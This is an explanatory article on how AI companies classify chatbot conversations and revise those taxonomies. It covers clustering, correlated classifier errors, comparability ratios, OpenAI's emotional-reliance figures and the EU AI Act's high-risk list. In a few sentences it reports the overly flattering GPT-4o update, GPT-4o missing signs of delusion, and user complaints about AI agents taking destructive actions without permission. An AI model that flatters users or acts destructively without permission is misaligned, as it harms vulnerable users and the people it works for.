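Researchers often test such methods on text by hiding some categories from a labelled collection and checking whether the software recovers them. A common choice is the set of 150 kinds of request that Larson and colleagues published in 2019. Each kind makes up about 0.67% of the requests that have a category, close to the 0.6% in the online-earning example. But the categories are all the same size, so the test has no small category that is similar to one 14 times as large. Each request is also short and has one purpose. Results on this collection will therefore probably be better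 than on real chatbot traffic.

### Occupations and clusters side by side

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts the same conversations by a fixed list of work tasks from O*NET and, separately, into clusters. The O*NET tasks link conversations to occupations and therefore to wages. For example, the June 2026 report found that marketing managers earn about twice as much per hour as editors, and that conversations matched to marketing managers' tasks involve about 2.5 times as much computation as those matched to editors' tasks, measured by the text that Claude processes and generates. Clustering alone couldn't have shown this because clusters aren't linked to wages.

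O*NET describes jobs, however, and about 35% of conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products on weekdays are personal, rising to almost half at weekends. For everyday uses, the report uses clusters of similar requests. People ask for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. These comparisons work only if the cluster boundaries stay the same throughout, so the clusters have to serve as a temporary fixed list.

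The task doesn't show what the user's job is, either. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, perhaps because managers use Claude for other kinds of work. The June report also adds a classifier that identifies more than 30 kinds of output. It found an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations, most often an explanation (17%) or a document or report (15%).

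A fixed task list such as O*NET can show that people are using Claude for a wider range of work, but not whether any of that work is new. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) covers a week in February 2026. According to The Decoder, the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic that week, down from 24% three months earlier. To find work that O*NET lacks, an analyst could cluster the conversations within each task and look for clusters that don't match the task's description.

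### Matching the design to the need

The right design depends on what the company already has and what it wants to know. Each one also has a place where people should check for missed uses:

| Need | Design | Where to check for misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises after a launch or before an election | Filter, then cluster | Conversations that the filter rejected |
| Regular rates when no good list exists | Draft a list, then classify | The broadest categories |
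| Errors in an existing classifier | Compare it with a second measure | Clusters that both rate as harmless |
| Warnings of new uses during routine labelling | Ask for gap reports | Conversations that the model says are covered |
| New categories beside well-labelled old ones | Generalized category discovery | Doubtful examples in the gold labels |

A company can combine several of these designs. It might use gap reports every month, cluster a fresh random sample twice a year, and add a filtered run whenever it releases a new capability.

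### When the same model does every step

These checks are less reliable when one model performs most of the steps. In Clio's filtered runs, Claude answers the users, filters the conversations, summarises them and names the clusters. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Claude may misread slang, sarcasm or references to recent events when summarising. If it doesn't recognise a new slang name for a drug, it may reject the conversation at the filter, describe it as innocent in the summary and give it a concern score of 1, so all three results would agree because of the same mistake.

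The same risk arises when a model judges quality. In *TnT-LLM*, GPT-4 drafted the categories, labelled the training data and rated the categories on the large multilingual test set, but three people had found a similar pattern on 200 English conversations. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026) measures Claude's success by asking Claude questions about the transcripts.

Shah, White and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies*, warn that when a model both writes and applies a taxonomy, the categories have no outside validation and a feedback loop may develop. For example, the model might write categories it finds easy to recognise, then apply them so consistently that they seem correct. The researchers propose that human experts and assessors check the taxonomy.

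A method that ecologists use to count animals shows how much a shared blind spot can hide. If two independent checks find *A* and *B* harmful conversations, and *C* of these appear in both sets, then:

estimated total = *A* × *B* / *C*

Suppose that a million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones. A classifier finds 700 and a concern score finds 800, and people confirm that all of these are harmful. If the two methods make unrelated mistakes, they will both find about 560 of the same conversations, and the formula gives 700 × 800 / 560, or 1,000. Together they have found 940, so the analyst learns that about 60 are missing. But if both tend to miss the same conversations, the score might find all 700 that the classifier found and 100 more. The estimate is then 700 × 800 / 700, or 800. Since 800 have already been found, the analyst would conclude that none are missing, although 200 harmful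 conversations remain.

Using another company's model for one of the checks should reduce the overlap, but probably not remove it, because the leading models are trained on much of the same text. People reading a random sample are less likely to make the same mistakes as the models, but they would have to read about 5,000 conversations to expect to find one of the 200. Complaints from users and reports from outside investigators cost much less, and they can reveal a use that the company's models consistently misread.

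## How taxonomies are revised

When a company finds a use that its taxonomy lacks, it has to decide whether to revise the taxonomy. A revision lets the company count the new use, but its figures may no longer be comparable with earlier ones. Keeping the taxonomy unchanged means rates stay comparable from month to month, but the new use remains hidden in other categories.

### What prompts a revision

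A growing residual category is an easy warning sign to track, although many new uses are never assigned to it. A cluster is better evidence of a new use if it persists. A cluster that appears in a single run of Clio may result from the choice of starting centres, but one that an analyst finds in four out of five monthly samples, with different users each time, probably represents a lasting use.

User reports and incidents, such as the emails that alerted OpenAI's leaders in March 2025, come from outside the traffic. They are little help in estimating how common a use is, but they often show why it matters.

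A new product feature is the only trigger whose date the company knows in advance. The company can draft categories before the launch and label a month of earlier traffic with them as a baseline. Without that preparation, the first complaints may arrive before anyone has a category for them. For example, Reddit posts about AI agents taking destructive actions without permission rose steeply in early 2026, as agents that could operate people's computers became more common.

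### What Reddit users reported and experts had listed

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) built a list of AI harms from social media posts. Harms are consequences, such as a leaked password, rather than uses, but complaints about them can reveal uses that a company has overlooked. The study also compared its list with one that experts had drawn up.

The researchers collected 5.7 million posts made in 1,000 Reddit communities from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 that seemed to concern harm from AI, summarised them and extracted short concepts such as "API token leaks". It merged similar concepts in batches of 200, leaving about 43,000, then arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. All the computing for the project cost about $3,500.

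Two researchers then checked the result against the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on expert literature. The Reddit list fully covered 13 of them, partly covered eight and missed three:

| Difference | Examples |
|---|---|
| In MIT's taxonomy only | Concentration of power, environmental harm, the welfare and rights of AI systems |
| Broader in MIT's taxonomy | Weapons development alongside cyberattacks, the interpretability of models alongside the transparency of platforms |
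| More detailed in the Reddit list | Four kinds of privacy harm, unfair pay algorithms in gig work |
| In the Reddit list only | Grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion |

Rowe and colleagues say MIT's taxonomy lacks four harms, but their own matching of the two lists supports this only for grief over a lost companion. The other three are unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, the use of people's data for training without their consent, and the burden on staff when employers adopt AI too early. They pair the gig-work subcategory with MIT's categories for unequal performance and declining job quality, and the consent subcategory with the one for the devaluation of human effort. The posts about early adoption fall mainly under "vendor hype", which partly matches "competitive dynamics". A company using MIT's list would therefore have reason to split some categories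 and add one.

The Reddit list has gaps for a different reason. Some posts did discuss concentrated power and weapons, but there were too few to justify separate categories. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing, and people rarely experience the concentration of power as a specific event in their own lives. A procedure that ranks themes by frequency will tend to drop rare dangers, however serious they are.

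The study also shows how quickly complaints can follow a change. Posts expressing grief over a companion rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Rowe and colleagues report that the effect was visible in their data within days. However, they built the list from all 18 months of posts, so both spikes were already in the data when they defined the grief category. They have not shown that a system running at the time would have recognised a new category that fast.

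The growth figures need similar care because the researchers chose the 1,000 communities for their high share of AI-harm posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the study. This would exaggerate the rise if it included communities that had only recently begun complaining about AI and left out those that had complained in early 2025 and then lost interest. The filter also accepted unrelated posts, and only 70% were about AI harm in a check of 50 it had accepted.

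### Five ways to change a list

A company can make five basic changes to a taxonomy. They differ in how much of the old record survives:

| Change | Example | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Create "earning money online" | No earlier figures for the new category, and its neighbours shrink |
| Split | Divide "health" into "symptoms and medicines" and "fitness and beauty" | The two parts still add up to the old category |
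| Merge | Combine "how-to advice" and "tutoring" | The old figures can be added together |
| Redefine | Count emotional support as "health" | The name stays the same but the figures no longer match |
| Retire | Drop a category that hardly anyone uses | The series ends, and its messages go elsewhere |

Splitting a category does the least damage, provided that the company keeps the parent category and the classifier assigns each question first to a parent and then to one of its parts. If the classifier uses a single list that includes the parts, the boundary with other categories may move. For example, after "health" is split, a question about protein powder that used to count as cooking might go to the new "fitness and beauty" part, so the parts would add up to more than the old "health" category.

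Merging is simple when each message has one label. With overlapping tags, the analyst has to subtract the messages that carried both.

Redefining a category is the easiest change to miss, because a chart of "health" from 2025 to 2027 looks continuous even if the definition changed halfway through. One precaution is to give each definition its own permanent code, such as "health-1" and "health-2", and never reuse a retired category's code. The two series then stay separate unless someone deliberately joins them.

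### When a use deserves its own category

Every new category needs a definition, gold labels and someone to maintain it, and it is one more category that the classifier and reviewers can confuse with others. Most new clusters don't justify the extra work and confusion, so a company needs tests to decide which ones should become categories.

The obvious test for giving a use its own category is size. A use with 0.6% of traffic, such as online earning in the earlier examples, is large enough to measure with a few thousand human labels. A use with 0.01% may be smaller than the classifier's false-alarm rate, in which case most of what the company charted would be errors. But size can't be the only test, or the company would repeat the Reddit list's omissions.

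A severe harm justifies its own category at a much smaller share of traffic than a harmless use does. A safety team would want to count requests for help with a poison even if they made up one message in a million, while crossword hints could make up 1% of traffic without anyone needing to know. The team might count the poison requests individually, since no estimated rate would be reliable.

Requiring a use to persist avoids spending effort on one that disappears before the gold labels are ready. The test should allow for intermittent uses. Tax questions peak just before the filing deadline, so an analyst who looked only at summer and autumn samples might conclude that people had stopped asking them.

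The last test is whether the category would change a decision. Before it is added, someone should be able to name a safety test, safeguard, policy or product plan that would differ if the category's rate were 2% instead of 0.2%. If nobody can, a note in the clustering report is enough. An online earning category would pass if the company planned to test how well its chatbot warns people about fraudulent job offers.

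Sometimes the company can combine existing categories instead of adding a new one. If it already tags minors, role-play and medicine doses, it can track questions like the fifteen-year-old's about her wounded scout by counting the conversations that carry all three tags.

### How emotional reliance became a measured category

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or mania, or of unhealthy emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* had already discussed emotional reliance in August 2024, reporting that some early testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together."

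In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They had run classifiers for emotional cues on more than 3 million conversations and found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of them. So OpenAI could detect something close to emotional reliance, but it did so only as a research project. The puzzling emails to its leaders arrived the same month, and the overly flattering GPT-4o update followed in April. In August, the company acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

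OpenAI's regular topic list couldn't measure emotional reliance, which is a relationship between the user and the product, because each label covers only the topic of one message. A person can depend on a chatbot while discussing homework or dinner. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports that in August 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the proportion of people using ChatGPT for "parasocial relationships" "very small". The closest figure in the company's study the following month was 0.4% of conversations for "games and role play", a label that covers requests such as "I want you to be my AI girlfriend."

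OpenAI set out the new categories in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025. The emotional reliance category distinguishes healthy use from patterns such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. The mental health category covers signs of psychosis and mania, as well as milder signals such as isolated delusions. OpenAI said it began with psychosis and mania because their symptoms are intense and serious, and because its existing work on suicide and self-harm covered the most acute form of depression.

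| Category | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent (an existing category) | 0.15% | 0.05% |

The last row mixes two definitions. Its figure for users counts only explicit indicators, while its figure for messages also counts implicit ones.

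These small percentages represent many people. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in July 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. At that size, 0.07% is about 490,000 people a week and 0.15% is about a million. The first category contains one message in 10,000, too few to qualify by size alone, but it qualified because of its severity.

It is also hard to measure, since one false alarm in 10,000 messages would be enough to produce the whole 0.01%. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect because they are rare, and that small differences in method could change the figures a lot. It published no confidence intervals, so the rates, which describe signs in text rather than diagnoses, are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

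The new categories led OpenAI to change its standard safety tests for future models. It announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to the tests, which until then had covered suicide and self-harm. The system card addendum for GPT-5.1, in November 2025, included both. For these tests, OpenAI had to define a good answer as well as a worrying message, and the definition of a good answer was harder to agree on. Clinicians who reviewed the models' responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

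OpenAI also warned that its definitions and tools would keep changing, so later measurements might not be directly comparable with these. The warning is reasonable, but outsiders won't be able to interpret a future change. If the company reported 0.04% for psychosis or mania next year, the figure could reflect fewer people in distress, a narrower definition or a classifier with fewer false alarms. Signals, its public dataset, doesn't help, since it still uses the topic list from 2025.

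### Keeping a series comparable

The most thorough solution is to relabel the old traffic with the new categories. The computing is rarely too expensive. Rowe and colleagues paid about $0.46 per thousand posts to filter Reddit with a small model, and at that price a company could relabel 27 months of samples, with a million messages each, for about $12,000. But the company must still have the messages. If users have since deleted their accounts, the relabelled history describes only those who stayed, and they may have used the product differently.

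The alternative is to label one sample under both definitions and calculate a *comparability ratio*:

comparability ratio = items in the category under the new definition / items under the old definition

Suppose a company widens its "health" category to include emotional support. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, 400 fit the old definition and 520 fit the new one, a ratio of 1.3. If last year's published rate was 3.0%, it becomes 3.0 × 1.3, or 3.9%, under the new definition. This year's rate of 5.2% is therefore an increase of 1.3 percentage points. Comparing it with the published 3.0% would overstate the increase as 2.2 points.

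Using the same conversations for both definitions makes the ratio much more precise. Suppose that 380 conversations meet both definitions, 20 meet only the old one and 140 meet only the new one. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 1.23 to 1.37. If the company had used a separate sample of 10,000 for each definition and found the same totals, the interval would have been 1.14 to 1.48, because chance differences between the samples would have added uncertainty. Both intervals assume correct labels, so classifier errors would add further uncertainty.

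A category can change even when the ratio is 1. If a revision moves 50 conversations out of a category and a different 50 into it, the total stays the same, but the category now describes something else. The company should therefore publish the number that moved in each direction as well as the ratio.

### When the ratio stops holding

The ratio of 1.3 is correct for the sample that produced it, but it holds for another year only if the number of conversations the revision adds or removes stays the same relative to the size of the old category.

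Emotional support may have been much rarer a year ago. Suppose 300 of 10,000 conversations sampled then met the old definition. As in this year's sample, the new definition keeps 95% of them, or 285, but it adds only 30 conversations about emotional support. The true ratio for that year is therefore 315/300, or 1.05. Applying this year's ratio would put last year's rate at 3.9%, when it was 3.15%. The company would report growth of 1.3 points when the category had grown by more than two, and emotional support, the use that prompted the revision, would be the fast-growing part.

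Death statistics offer a well-documented case. Countries classify causes of death with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and the United States switched from its ninth revision to its tenth in 1999. To link the two, the National Center for Health Statistics took most of the death records from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again under ICD-10. Anderson and colleagues published the first ratios in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD-9 and ICD-10* (2001):

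| Cause | Deaths in 1998 (ICD-9) | Ratio | 1998 in ICD-10 terms | Deaths in 1999 (ICD-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 91,871 | 0.70 | About 64,100 | 63,730 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 22,725 | 1.55 | About 35,300 | 44,536 |

The new classification accounted for nearly all of an apparent 31% fall in deaths from influenza and pneumonia in one year. Deaths from Alzheimer's appeared to double, but the rise was about 26% after adjusting by the ratio. For very broad groups such as heart disease and cancer, the ratios were within 2% of 1, because most reclassified deaths moved between smaller categories.

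The ratio for pneumonia is low because the coding rules changed. Many death certificates list pneumonia together with another illness, and under ICD-10 coders more often treat the pneumonia as a result of the other illness and count the death under that illness. The ratio therefore depends on how many of the people who die with pneumonia also have another illness. In an epidemic that killed mainly healthy young adults, few certificates would list another illness, so multiplying the ICD-9 count by 0.70 would remove deaths that coders would still attribute to pneumonia under ICD-10.

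The ratio for Alzheimer's is based on the words doctors wrote on certificates in 1996, so it can't correct for later changes in wording. If by 1999 doctors were writing "Alzheimer's" where they had once written "senility", that change would account for part of the remaining 26%.

A company can reduce these risks by calculating ratios for samples from several dates, and separately for groups such as adults and minors. If the ratios differ a lot, it should relabel the old traffic or show a break in the chart instead of using a single ratio. A wholly new category always requires relabelling, because there is no old count to multiply.

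### What changed in OpenAI Signals 3.0

OpenAI has kept its topic prompts unchanged, but its published figures don't form one continuous series. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that version 3.0, released in October 2026, raised the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and restated the earlier months. Researchers can therefore compare months within version 3.0, but the restated figures don't exactly match those in earlier releases.

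Joining figures from different releases can reverse a trend. In the 2025 paper on ChatGPT use, requests unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. Rijo reports that in version 3.0 of Signals they rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. Someone who compared the paper's 2025 figure with the 2026 figure from Signals would think that personal use had begun to decline. The same happens with requests for information, which Search Engine Journal reported at 24% in the 2025 paper. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports them at about one in five in version 3.0, after a smaller rise than the earlier data had shown.

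One reason for the gap is how OpenAI samples messages. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, which accompanied the first release of Signals, the 2025 paper picked conversations at random and then one message from each. Signals picks messages at random from all conversations, so long conversations count for more. If half of all conversations were tutoring sessions with ten user messages and half were translations with two, the first method would put tutoring at 50% and the second at 83%. Both figures would be correct, since the first measures tutoring's share of conversations and the second its share of messages, and they would differ even with the same taxonomy.

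The privacy settings have changed too. Rijo reports an epsilon of 1 for July to September 2026 and a looser setting for earlier months. The setting of 1 is stricter than the 2 that OpenAI used in version 1.0. Version 3.0 also omits any figure based on 100 or fewer weighted requests, so a topic in a small country could disappear from the data if it fell from 105 requests to 95.

It is less clear whether the list of labels has changed. OpenAI's guide to version 1.0 has 24 labels, while Rijo counts 23 in version 3.0. Removing a label would have meant editing a prompt, but the guide to version 3.0 describes the prompts as the same as those used in the 2025 paper. The difference is therefore more likely to come from counting than from a revision, perhaps because "other" and "unclear" were treated as one label.

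Media requests grew from 2.0% of messages in July 2024 to 8.8% in September 2026. Because the prompts were kept, the definition of a media request stayed the same, so a change of wording can't explain the rise. The growth in media requests also explains little of the decline in writing. With media requests excluded, writing still fell from 34.8% to 23.5% of requests, almost as steeply as in the published figures.

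However, analysts can learn little from the old list about what people are making. It has only three labels for media: creating an image, analysing an image, and generating or finding other media. Examples of the last include a YouTube video, presentation slides, a mortgage spreadsheet and a podcast about ancient history. OpenAI then publishes all three labels as one topic. That was detailed enough in 2024, when media made up one message in 50. At nearly one in 11, the category could contain several uses larger than online earning. Some of them, such as altering photographs of real people, carry risks that drawing a cartoon rabbit doesn't.

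By the tests above, media is a good candidate for a split. OpenAI could keep the topic and its three labels, then run a second prompt only on messages that already have one of those labels. The overall series would continue, and the company could apply the second prompt to the old samples if it still has them.

A fixed prompt also can't correct for people moving between products. Rijo reports that help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6% of requests to ChatGPT, but Signals leaves out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and some of those requests have probably moved there. The chart would show the same fall whether people had stopped coding with AI or switched tools.

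### The EU's list of high-risk uses

A company can revise its taxonomy whenever it likes, but changing a list written into law requires a formal procedure. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems for certain high-risk uses, listed in Annex III. The annex divides these uses into eight broad areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The employment area, for example, includes software that filters job applications.

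Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can add a use to the high-risk list, or change one already there, without a new law. The system must be intended for one of the list's eight areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider, among other things, how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, and how easily its effects can be reversed. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

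Removing a use is harder to justify than no longer counting one, because the Commission must show both that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection.

The Commission can't create a new area through this procedure. A companion chatbot that only exchanges text with lonely adults fits none of the eight existing areas, so even strong evidence of emotional reliance wouldn't allow the Commission to add it. Legislators would have to amend the Act itself. The Commission must consider each year whether the list needs changing, but its first scheduled review of the areas isn't due until August 2028, with later ones every four years.
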